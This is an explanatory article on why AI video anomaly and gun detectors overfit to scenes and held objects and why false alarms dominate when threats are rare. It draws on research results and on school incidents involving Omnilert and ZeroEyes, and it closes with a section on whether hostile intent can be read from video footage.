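In scene overfitting, a model learns to recognise the place where threats happened instead of the threat. If a training set includes a video of a van exploding at a petrol station but none of a van filling up and driving away, a detector can lower its loss by giving high scores to petrol stations or vans. No label in the training set will contradict those scores. Liu and colleagues, who give the example of the van, point out that UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD don't include both harmless and abnormal videos of the same place. These datasets come largely from the web, where people seldom upload security footage in which nothing happens.

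Labeling only whole videos makes it easy for a model to learn the place instead of the threat. Suppose a one-minute video shows a six-second robbery in a cramped shop that is visible throughout. Training on the segment the model scores highest teaches it to give the shop a higher threat score, whichever segment that is, but teaches it to recognize the robbery only if that segment shows the robbery.

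Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2019, when Liu and Ma published the conference paper *Exploring Background-bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*. *Anomaly Locality in Video Surveillance* (2019) added boxes around the unusual events in 100 UCF-Crime videos, so that a model could learn from that part of the picture instead of the full frame. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) found that detectors also learn misleading cues other than the place, such as the smoke and sudden movement that often accompany a crime. In one example, the detector reacted to drastic motion but was less sensitive to the subtle vandalism that was the real event.

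### Swapping the scenes

The ShanghaiTech dataset has normal and abnormal footage from the same campus cameras, which allowed Liu and colleagues to test for scene overfitting directly. They trained detectors on normal videos from scenes 1 to 6 and abnormal videos from scenes 7 to 10, so the place alone predicted the label. An easy test used both kinds of video from scenes 11 to 13, which the detectors had never seen. A hard test went back to the training scenes and swapped them, with abnormal videos from scenes 1 to 6 and normal ones from scenes 7 to 10. The first version of the paper tested a detector called PEL, and Liu and colleagues added VadCLIP in a revision of October 2025. The false alarm rates are for a threshold of 0.5:

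| Test | PEL: AUC | PEL: false alarms | VadCLIP: AUC | VadCLIP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 94.55% | 0.38% | 77.13% | 17.53% |
| Training scenes, swapped | 16.35% | 44.10% | 36.46% | 53.86% |

An AUC of 16.35%, far below the 50% that random scores would give, means that PEL ranked a random abnormal frame above a random normal one only about 16% of the time. PEL could still tell the two groups apart, since reversing its scores would give an AUC of 83.65%. But it relied on a cue that accompanied abnormal events in training and normal ones in the test. A model that recognised only the scene would still get an AUC above 0, because the abnormal videos also contain harmless frames. It would score those frames the same as the abnormal ones, and a tie counts as half a correct pair. An operator can't fix the problem by reversing the scores, because nobody knows in advance which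 cameras resemble the places where the threats were filmed.

The experiment is deliberately extreme. It has only ten training scenes, each paired with one kind of video, and the hard test reverses every pairing. It shows that detectors rely on the place when it perfectly predicts the label in training, but not how much they rely on it after training on UCF-Crime, which has a far greater variety of places.

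### Harmless videos of crime scenes

To answer that question, Liu and colleagues needed harmless footage of the places in UCF-Crime and MSAD. As none existed, they generated it:

1. They picked one frame from each of a selection of abnormal training videos. The frame had to be sharp, nearly free of watermarks and from a moment when nothing abnormal was happening.
2. A video generator turned the frame into a short clip, following a written description of ordinary behaviour. The generator then extended the clip from its last frame.
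3. The researchers checked every video and regenerated the poor ones.

One video replaces an explosion with a cleaner walking around, and another replaces a fire with a corgi entering the room. There are 100 videos of about 15 seconds each for UCF-Crime and 67 of about 10 seconds each for MSAD. Four of the UCF-Crime frames produced five videos each, so the 100 videos come from 84 originals.

Every alert on these videos is a false alarm. The table gives the false alarm rates, at a threshold of 0.5, of detectors trained on UCF-Crime with whole-video labels. The last column comes from the revised paper, which also ran four of the detectors on the MSAD videos, whose scenes they had not seen in training:

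| Detector | Real test videos | Generated videos, training scenes | Generated videos, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-TSA | 5.5% | 100% | – |
| RTFM | 12.9% | 82.3% | 28.2% |
| PEL | 0.5% | 56.2% | 12.4% |
| VadCLIP | 2.4% | 44.2% | 20.1% |
| MGFN | 3.3% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| UR-DMU | 1.1% | 18.0% | – |

A low false alarm rate on real videos did not reliably predict a low rate on generated footage. PEL had the lowest rate on real videos but gave false alarms on more than half of the generated footage of its training scenes. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced PEL's rate only to 39.3% and UR-DMU's to 17.1%, so many of these false alarms had high scores.

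Detectors trained on MSAD also gave more false alarms on generated videos of their own training scenes. PEL's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 14.5%, UR-DMU's from 13.6% to 70.0% and VadCLIP's from 7.7% to 86.6%. MGFN's rose from 56.5% to 100%, but it was already unusable because it gave false alarms on more than half of ordinary footage.

These figures don't predict the false alarm rate at a new customer's site, because the detectors were trained on footage of the same places that appear in the videos. They are more relevant to a customer who supplies footage of its own incidents. If a petrol station supplies a recording of a robbery for training, the retrained detector might give more false alarms there, unless the station also supplies footage of ordinary days.

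### Could the generator be to blame?

Generated video is itself a distribution shift, so the detector's false alarms might come mainly from slightly unnatural movement or texture rather than from the place. Liu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against this explanation.

The first compares the statistics of generated and real surveillance footage, using features that a neural network extracts from each. On a measure for single images, where lower means more similar, the UCF-Crime set scored 149.5 and the MSAD set 140.4, compared with 202.6 for UBnormal, an older set of synthetic videos. On a measure for moving video, the scores were 530.2, 461.0 and 698.0, respectively. UBnormal is easy to beat because it consists of 3D animation, and the paper doesn't report how one set of real footage scores against another.

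The last column of the table is better evidence. Generated videos of unfamiliar places caused far fewer false alarms than generated videos of the training scenes, although still more than real footage. If the generator alone were responsible, both kinds of generated video should cause about the same number. PEL's false-alarm rate was 0.5% on real videos, 12.4% on generated videos of unfamiliar scenes and 56.2% on generated videos of familiar ones. For all four detectors, the difference between unfamiliar and familiar generated scenes accounted for more than half of the total rise.

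Liu and colleagues conclude that the difference between real and generated video doesn't explain the false alarms. This is probably true of most of them, but the two sets they compared also differ in generator, resolution and source footage. CLIP-TSA, which gave false alarms on every frame at both thresholds, has no result for unfamiliar scenes, so its 100% false alarm rate could have a technical cause. Generating videos of unfamiliar UCF-Crime test scenes with the same generator would better separate the effect of generated video from the effect of unfamiliar scenes.

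### Do finer labels weaken the shortcut?

A whole-video label marks every moment of an abnormal video "abnormal", including the harmless ones. Labels that give the crime's start and end times mark the harmless moments "normal", so in a video of a shop robbery, the loss penalises a model that gives the shop a high score before the robber comes in.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of UR-DMU that used the same network with different labels for UCF-Crime. These were their false alarm rates:

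| Labels | Real test videos, threshold 0.5 | Generated videos, threshold 0.5 | Generated videos, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 1.1% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| One mark per event | 1.6% | 21.9% | 12.9% |
| Full start and end times | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |

Full labels gave the fewest false alarms in every column. Single marks did better than whole-video labels at the higher threshold but slightly worse at the lower one, by about four of the 100 videos. The whole-video version came from a different research team than the other two, and its training may have differed in other ways. The comparison is stronger evidence for full labels than for single marks, even though single marks greatly improved AUC on the ordinary test.

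### Why the usual scores miss it

AUC compares every abnormal frame with every normal frame in the test set, and nearly all of these pairs come from two different videos. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, split the score accordingly:

AUC = *w* · AUC(same video) + (1 − *w*) · AUC(different videos)

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both frames come from the same video, which is 0.388% for UCF-Crime and 0.071% for XD-Violence. If a detector went from ranking frames at random within each UCF-Crime video to ranking them perfectly, while its ranking across videos stayed the same, its AUC would rise by only 0.19 percentage points.

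Song and Lee trained simple classifiers that give each video a single score and copied that score to all its frames. Such a classifier can't tell a robbery from the quiet minutes before it. The best AUC was still 81.4% on UCF-Crime and 97.2% on ShanghaiTech, where the full detector CLIP-TSA reached 97.7% with the same features. The classifiers may have recognised the place or picked up the event somewhere in the video, and AUC doesn't show which.

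Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared frames only within the same video. This removes most of the advantage of recognising a place, since a fixed camera shows the same background throughout. Song and Lee recommend reporting this within-video AUC next to the usual AUC. On ShanghaiTech it was 82.6% for CLIP-TSA and, by construction, 50% for the classifiers. Within-video AUC does not measure false alarms on ordinary days. A detector could rank the frames in each video perfectly while scoring every moment in a shop above the alarm threshold, as long as it scored robberies slightly higher.

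### When the place does matter

A detector that ignored the place would make other mistakes. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a boxing match, where fighting is normal in the ring but not in the audience. Cropping the picture to the two fighters could remove the ropes that show they are in the ring.

Mumcu and colleagues tested several methods on StreetScene, a dataset from a single street where abnormal events include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three methods that need no training on the dataset had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.85 on UCF-Crime but only 0.49 to 0.56 on StreetScene. Two methods trained on normal footage of the street reached 0.67. Some of this gap reflects differences in what counts as abnormal, since general models target fights and burglaries rather than illegal parking.

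A fourth method, VERA, fell from 0.86 to 0.00, but this isn't a reversal like PEL's. VERA classified every frame as normal, so it ranked no frame above any other. Ties usually count as half, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

*Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* argues that most detectors mix scene, movement and signs of an anomaly in one internal representation. Its method uses separate queries for scenes and actions, which is meant to keep information about the scene available without letting it dominate.

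### Phones, wallets and bank cards

Weapon detectors can learn a similar shortcut from the way people hold things. If every dark object in a raised hand in the training images is a pistol, a detector can lower its loss by recognizing the hand alone. Adding hard negatives, such as images of a phone held like a pistol, makes the hand insufficient for telling the two apart.

In the simplest case, the loss for a harmless object with a weapon score of *s* is −ln(1 − *s*). A patch of empty wall might have a score of 0.01 and a loss of 0.01. A phone in a raised hand might have a score of 0.8 and a loss of 1.61, as much as 160 such patches. The training update lowers the score for the features that produced the 0.8, including the raised hand. Images of real pistols in raised hands push that score back up, so the model can reduce the loss on both kinds of image only by using features that distinguish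 pistols from phones, such as a barrel or a trigger guard.

Dumitru and Spînu used 2,071 images of phones, banknotes, wallets and bank cards as hard negatives. The images all came from a collection that also contains pistols and knives, so the detector couldn't dismiss a phone just by recognising the collection's style. They credit these images for the detector's high precision, but they didn't train a version without them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

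In *AnomalyCraft-700K*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole events. They generated 40,100 short videos covering 29 kinds of abnormal event, with harmless counterparts for each kind. The counterpart to shoplifting, for instance, shows someone putting goods into a bag under staff supervision. Two small vision-language models answered multiple-choice questions about the harmless counterparts. Training on the dataset raised their accuracy from 74.6% to 98.8% and from 73.6% to 98.6%.

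This shows that the models can learn the distinction in generated video, but Long and colleagues didn't test them on real footage. They also didn't train a version without the harmless counterparts, so some of the gain may come from the other videos or from practice with the question format. The models may also have learned a new shortcut, such as treating any scene with a staff member as harmless.

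### Which additional footage helps?

A simple estimate shows why more footage of the same kind makes scene overfitting worse. Suppose a model is trained on *k* crime videos and *m* harmless videos from small shops, and estimates the chance that the next shop video shows a crime as (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 2). The added 1 and 2 make the estimate 50% before training.

| Crime videos from shops | Harmless videos from shops | Estimated chance of a crime |
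|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 92% |
| 100 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

A neural network doesn't calculate this fraction, but minimizing its loss pushes it in the same direction. Each added video of a shop robbery strengthens the association between shops and crime unless videos of ordinary shopping balance it. If half of all training videos show crimes, as in UCF-Crime, an estimate of 50% for shops means that the setting doesn't help predict crime, so the model has to use something else to separate the videos. Adding ten harmless shop videos to a hundred robberies barely weakens the shortcut.

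The two kinds of footage should also match in everything except the event. If the robberies happen at night and the ordinary shopping by day, the model can use darkness as a shortcut instead of the shop. The best source is usually the camera that recorded the incident, because its owner may still have hours of ordinary footage from the same angle and time of day. Even then, balancing may not remove a shortcut completely, as Compton and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

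## Why are most alerts false when threats are rare?

A school's cameras film harmless scenes almost all the time, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are guns to find. A detector with excellent test scores can therefore have very low precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Training on hard negatives and on ordinary footage of the places it monitors can lower its false alarm rate, but most of its alerts may still be false.

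### How prevalence determines precision

Let π be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate. A share π · *R* of all frames show a gun and set off an alert. A share (1 − π) · *F* show no gun and set off an alert anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = π · *R* / (π · *R* + (1 − π) · *F*)

In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, the weapon detector had a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4.4%. Its precision was 67% because one frame in ten showed a gun. If only one frame in 1,000 did, a million frames would include 1,000 with a gun and 999,000 without. The detector would correctly flag 800 frames and falsely flag 44,400. Its precision would fall to 1.8%, although its recall, false alarm rate and AUC would not change.

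When guns are rare, *F* must be as low as about π · *R* for half the alerts to be correct. If one frame in 10 million shows a gun and recall is 80%, the detector can raise at most one false alarm per 12.5 million harmless frames.

### Six false alarms a day

If a school has 200 cameras and its software makes one decision per camera per second for eight hours a day, the software makes 200 · 28,800, or 5.76 million, decisions a day. If only one in a million decisions about harmless footage is a false alarm, a rate too low to measure with a test set of a few thousand images, the school gets about 5.8 false alarms a day, or about 10,400 over 1,800 school days (roughly ten years). If one real gun appears in that time and the detector catches it, about one alert in 10,400 is correct.

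This assumes that every false decision produces a separate alert. In practice, an umbrella that looks like a rifle will probably still look like one a second later. Suppose each false decision has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that they come in runs of ten on average. If the software groups each run into one alert, the school gets about 0.6 false alarms a day. That is much easier to manage, but it still adds up to 1,040 false alarms for one gun over the ten years.

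Because neighbouring frames are similar, the software also gains less from waiting for a detection to repeat over several frames before raising an alert. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would leave the school with one false alarm in nearly a thousand school years. But nine in ten of the runs described above last at least two seconds, so the rule removes only a tenth of the grouped alerts. Waiting filters out brief flickers, which may be why it removed most of the false fire alarms in Dumitru and Spînu's test, but it does little about an object that keeps looking like a gun. The similarity between frames can also cause the detector to miss real guns. A pistol in view for ten seconds gives it ten chances, but if a hand covers most of the pistol, the detector may miss it every time.

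### Correcting scores from a balanced training set

Developers need many examples of threats, so threats are far more common in their training sets than at any real site, which makes the model's scores too high there. The earlier example, in which a score of 0.9 became a probability of 0.5, assumed a gun in one frame in ten, but guns are much rarer than that at a school. If *s* is the score, π₀ the prevalence in training and π the prevalence at the site, the corrected odds are:

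*s*/(1 − *s*) · [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If half the training frames show a gun, the last bracket equals 1. The corrected probabilities are then:

| Score | Gun in 1 frame in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

A school that has never had a gun on camera can only guess the prevalence of guns, but the last column shows that a score corrected with even a rough guess is far more informative than the raw score. The correction also assumes that the score was accurate for the training set and that guns and harmless objects look the same at the site as they did in that set. It keeps the frames in the same order, so it doesn't make the detector better at telling guns from harmless objects, and it produces the same alerts as raising the threshold on the raw scores by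 an equivalent amount. The corrected score does give a guard who sees it a realistic idea of the danger.

### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose that, on a suitable scale, the scores of harmless frames and of gun frames form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres five standard deviations apart. This imaginary detector has an almost perfect AUC of 0.9998. At the school with 200 cameras, different thresholds would give these results, counting each false decision as one alarm:

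| False alarm rate | False alarms at the school | Share of gun frames that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 576 a day | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 58 a day | 77% |
| 1 in a million | 5.8 a day | 60% |
| 1 in 10 million | one every 1.7 days | 42% |
| 1 in 100 million | one every 17 days | 27% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms lowers recall by 13 to 18 percentage points. At the strictest setting, the detector still raises about 100 false alarms in ten years and misses nearly three in four frames that contain a gun.

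The right threshold for an alert depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the harm from missing a gun and *C* the harm from a false alarm. An alert is worthwhile if the corrected probability of a gun is above *C*/(*C* + *M*). If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all its alerts will be false. But *C* is small only if a false alarm means that somebody spends a few seconds looking at a picture. It is much larger if armed police arrive, so a sensible procedure requires stronger evidence for calling the police than for showing a guard an image.

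### Antioch, Kenwood and Lawton Chiles

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. The school was running Omnilert's gun detection software, which raised no alert. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the software did not fail to recognise the gun (Futurism, *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble After It Fails*). The company later confirmed to the magazine Undark that the gun was never in view of a camera running the software (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). The location had cameras, and Omnilert now recommends turning on detection for every eligible one.

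An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026. NewsChannel 5 reports in *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* that his complaint alleges the school district's spokesman gave a different explanation, saying the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". The difference matters because a lower threshold might catch a distant gun but can't catch one outside the picture. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how distance, lighting and camera placement limit detection. No court has established these allegations.

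Recall on a test set counts only guns that appear in the images. If cameras running detection cover 60% of the places where someone might draw a gun, and the software finds 80% of the guns they film, it will find 48% of all guns drawn.

The best-documented false alarm occurred at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a lift home after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged his bag of crisps as a possible gun. A company spokesman said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that monitoring staff forwarded the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and that to most people it still did. Allen saw the image and said it looked like a bag of crisps.

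Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

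Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the position and angle of his hand, not just the bag, had triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone, which made the cancellation easy to overlook. Fifteen people had received the alert. The inspector advised the district to reconsider that number, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The investigators could not confirm that administrators had received the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

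The inspector also found no racial bias, noting that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part, possibly in the principal's decision too. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, so comparing false alarm rates across racial groups would provide stronger evidence than describing the software's inputs.

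The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. They allege unlawful searches and negligence, and they want damages and a ban on the software until the county has adequate procedures for checking and cancelling alerts, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They say officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. They also allege in the complaint that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90% and that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of it more than ten minutes after the cancellation, IBTimes UK reports in *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has yet tested these claims. If the 90% was an uncorrected score from a model whose training data contained a large share of guns, the real probability of a gun was far lower.

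On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' software flagged a student with a clarinet. The boy was wearing camouflage and holding the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report quoted in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). He had dressed as a military character from a film for the school's Christmas dress-up day. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the image apparently got past ZeroEyes' human reviewers too. Police recognised the clarinet when they looked at the security footage.

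### What human review filters out

Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County, according to the inspector general's figures in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The same figures show that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So out of every 2,500 flagged objects, about 100 reached the schools and fewer than one required a call to the police.

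The students' lawsuit, citing the inspector, overstates the figures when it claims that more than 99% of alerts were false. As Matthews points out, some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Others could be irrelevant alerts, which are correct under the system's settings but involve no threat, such as an alert about a police officer's pistol.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. He doesn't say at which stage he counted them. If they are the 4% that passed Omnilert's review, the software flags about 300 objects a day across the county's 7,000 to 9,500 cameras, or one for every 23 to 32 cameras. That would make the imaginary school above, with one false alarm a day for every 35 cameras, fairly realistic.

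With the same 96% filter, that school would receive about 415 false alarms in ten years, or roughly one every four school days, instead of 10,400. This assumes that the reviewers wouldn't dismiss the one real gun, but the 96% figure doesn't measure that. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would filter out 100% of the false alarms and also miss the gun. Measuring how often reviewers miss guns would require mixing images of real or replica guns into their normal work.

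Reviewers also expect to see a threat because the computer has reported one. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, argues that people who are told by a computer that there is a gun, and who know that seconds may count, will tend to call the object a weapon. He was commenting on the clarinet, in a news report in the AI Incident Database. His claim is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Penquitt and colleagues' finding that annotators chose a class more often when they saw it suggested. Even an unbiased reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a gun should probably forward the image, as long as the next person treats it as a 10% chance.

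Frequent false alarms may have the opposite effect. In the same report, Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns of alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. Either effect could be stronger at a given site, depending on how many alerts reviewers see and whether they learn how their past decisions turned out.

A second review helps most when the reviewer has new information, because two people who look at the same blurred picture are likely to make the same mistake. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff approved an image, then sent it to the district with a short video and the camera's location. The district's reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

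### 4,000 alerts and 160 apprehensions

ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy, but one of its executives told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026. More than 160 of them, or about 4%, led police to apprehend someone, which doesn't necessarily mean an arrest.

Neither precision nor recall can be calculated from these figures. The remaining 96% can't all be counted as false alarms, because a person with a gun may have left before the police came, or staff may have recognised a toy and called nobody. A security officer at one client school told KTNV that the company contacts the school even about things that are only "somewhat suspicious", so some of the 4,000 alerts may never have been reports of a gun. Some of the people the police apprehended may not have had a gun either, since an incident like the one at Kenwood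 would count as an apprehension.

Calculating recall would require knowing how many guns the software or the analysts missed, while the false alarm rate would depend on how many images analysts dismissed and how much footage there was. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes both real and fake ones.

### The case for accepting false alarms

In its statement to WMAR-2 News about the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised for what the four students went through, but defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". In the threshold formula, *M* is enormous and *C* is small, so a low threshold is the right choice. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, compares the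 technology to fire alarms, which also go off regularly without a fire, and says this doesn't necessarily mean the system has failed.

The comparison with fire alarms holds only while a false alarm does little harm. A false fire alarm usually sends pupils outside for a few minutes, whereas the false alarm at Kenwood led police to point guns at a boy. Better procedures can make such outcomes rarer without any change to the detector. According to SecurityInfoWatch, a security official in a neighbouring district with the same software said his programme had had no false alarm that serious, and credited sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. But the number of alerts still matters. If a district receives 12 a day and its staff mishandle one in 1,000, it will have a serious incident about every 12 weeks.

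The benefit is also uncertain, since an alert prevents harm only if it comes early enough for someone to act. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, said he had never seen a shooting that lacked notification, according to Futurism. The Antioch shooting lasted 17 seconds. Even if a camera had caught the gun at the first shot, a human check lasting three to five seconds, the time ZeroEyes quotes for its own, would have used up a good part of that time before anyone called the police. An alert would be much more useful if the attacker first crossed a car park with a rifle in plain view of a camera.

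## Can intent be read from video?

A gun alert matters because of what the person holding the gun may do next. A camera records only objects and movements, so anyone who wants to know the person's intent has to infer it. Whether that is possible depends on how visibly people who mean harm differ from people who don't, and on how early the difference appears.

### From object to threat

A label can describe a scene at several levels. The table applies five of them to the person who takes a T-shirt from a shop, who may be a thief or an employee, and to a person with a rifle:

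| Level | What the label records | Person with a shirt | Person with a rifle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | What is in the picture | A shirt and a bag | A rifle |
| Action | What the person does | Puts the shirt in the bag | Carries the rifle through a station |
| Event | What is happening | A theft, or a stock transfer | An attack, or a patrol |
| Intent | What the person means to do | Keep the shirt without paying, or take it to another branch | Shoot people, or protect them |
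| Threat | How likely and how serious harm is | A small loss, or none | Several deaths, or none |

The thief and the employee can handle the same objects and perform the same actions. A person's intent can also differ from what they end up doing. A customer might leave with a shirt because they forgot to pay for it, and a thief who planned to steal the shirt might put it back after noticing a guard.

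Software can easily slip from describing what a person is doing to guessing what they will do next. *Hoi2Anomaly* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that links people in an image to objects and actions and then writes a caption. For a picture of a soldier carrying a gun and running away from an explosion, the caption listed "maybe shoot" as an anomaly, which is a guess about the soldier's next action. The training labels encourage such guesses because Wang and colleagues marked the interactions between people and objects as abnormal if the image showed an abnormal event. The label for holding a gun therefore depended on what else was happening in the image.

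### Labels made with hindsight

Intent can't be seen directly, so annotators have to infer it, often knowing how the video ended. In *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024) studied where camera operators look when they judge whether violence is coming. Four research assistants had searched more than 800 hours of British street footage for scenes that ended in physical aggression. The researchers assumed these scenes included hostile intent and labelled them "fight". Each fight clip showed the 16 seconds before the violence started. Other clips showed confrontations, play and neutral scenes, matched for location, time of day and number of people.

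The "fight" label depends on what happened after the clip. If a friend steps in just before a man throws a punch, the scene is labeled a confrontation, even though the man's intent is the same as if he had thrown it. UCF-Crime's theft labels, many of which new viewers rejected, probably also relied on information that isn't in the video.

A model trained on outcome labels learns to predict fights, which may be all a guard needs. But its score does not measure how well it recognises hostility.

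### Two people with the same pixels

Suppose two people carry rifles through a station and look the same on camera, but only one means harm. No classifier given only the video can tell them apart, because it produces the same output for the same input.

The argument also applies to groups. If *x* stands for the footage of an armed person, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person is hostile:

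P(hostile | *x*) = P(hostile) · P(*x* | hostile) / [P(hostile) · P(*x* | hostile) + P(lawful) · P(*x* | lawful)]

If hostile and lawful carriers are equally likely to produce footage *x*, then P(*x* | hostile) and P(*x* | lawful) cancel out in Bayes' rule, and P(hostile | *x*) equals P(hostile), the share of armed people who are hostile.

If one in 100 visibly armed people is hostile and they all look alike on video, the best estimate for each person is a 1% chance of being hostile. A developer who studies 10,000 armed people can estimate the hostile share to within about 0.2 percentage points, and studying a million narrows that to about 0.02, but the extra data doesn't help identify which person is hostile.

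### What moves the probability

Now suppose that 95% of lawful carriers wear a uniform and no attackers do. The 100 people divide as follows:

| | Hostile | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| In uniform | 0 | 94.05 |
| Not in uniform | 1 | 4.95 |

An armed person without a uniform has about a 17% probability of being hostile. Uniforms help separate the two groups because 100% of attackers are out of uniform, compared with 5% of lawful carriers. The absence of a uniform is therefore 20 times as likely for an attacker, which raises the odds of hostility from 1:99 to about 1:5.

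Further information changes the 17% in the same way. The shares in this table are invented, and each row starts from an armed person without a uniform:

| Added information | True of attackers | True of lawful carriers without a uniform | New probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharper picture confirms the rifle | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| The person is on the site's list of plain-clothes officers | 1% | 90% | 0.2% |
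| The person is not on the list | 99% | 10% | 67% |
| The person points the rifle at somebody | 60% | 1% | 92% |

The sharper picture adds nothing because what it shows is true of both groups. The list makes a large difference, but it isn't in the footage, so more video can't replace it. The uniform is visible, but a detector trained only on the label "gun" isn't trained to treat a uniformed carrier differently.

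Attackers can also adapt by wearing uniforms. If half of them did, the probability that an armed person without a uniform is hostile would fall from 17% to 9%, and the probability for someone in uniform would rise from zero to 0.5%. Software that ignored everyone in uniform would then miss half the attackers.

### Can people see trouble coming?

The argument depends on hostile and harmless people looking the same. But if viewers can tell in advance which scenes will turn violent, the footage must contain some information about what will happen.

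In *What happens next?*, Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004) tested whether people can read intent from video, using 100 scenes from British towns and cities. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 were as similar to those as possible but led to no crime, and 64 were neutral. Fifty professional observers and 50 untrained people rated each scene on a six-point scale. Both groups could tell the scenes that led to crime from their harmless matches, and gestures and body position were especially useful. In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report that accuracy on these two sets of scenes was 69.5% for the professionals and 72% for the untrained group, who were students.

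Other results are weaker. According to Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, Grant and Williams showed 24 clips to 12 camera operators and 12 other people in 2011. The operators classified 55.5% of the clips correctly and the others 46.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that the professionals in Troscianko's study had lost an advantage because each clip froze on its last frame for five seconds, which gave everyone time to find the important detail. They showed 20 clips from Nottingham to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public. Ten clips stopped just before an assault, theft or act of criminal damage, and ten similar ones led to no crime. For half the viewers, each clip ended with a black screen instead of a frozen frame.

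The viewers correctly identified 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones. Police officers were more likely than the other viewers to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. They seemed better at telling the two kinds of clip apart only when the screen went black, and that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.078). The officers were better at choosing the type of crime from four options, getting 55.7% correct against the other viewers' 49.6%.

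Viewers predicted a crime for 73% of the clips that led to one and for 35% of those that didn't, so a prediction of crime roughly doubled the odds. If one scene in 100 leads to a crime, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Predictions might be more informative on ordinary footage, where harmless scenes are usually easier to recognise than these closely matched ones. But the clips ran right up to the crime, and one even showed a man drawing back his arm to throw a punch, so predictions from earlier footage might be less informative.

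People are worse at spotting concealed weapons. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, 2025) searched 14,812 records and found only four suitable studies of how well police officers or camera operators identify threats. In one set of experiments, police officers and students did slightly better than chance at recognising a man with a hidden handgun. When they had to choose which of two people had an unstable device in a backpack, they were right exactly half the time. The videos were staged, so the experiments tested whether a hidden object changes how someone moves, not whether hostile intent does.

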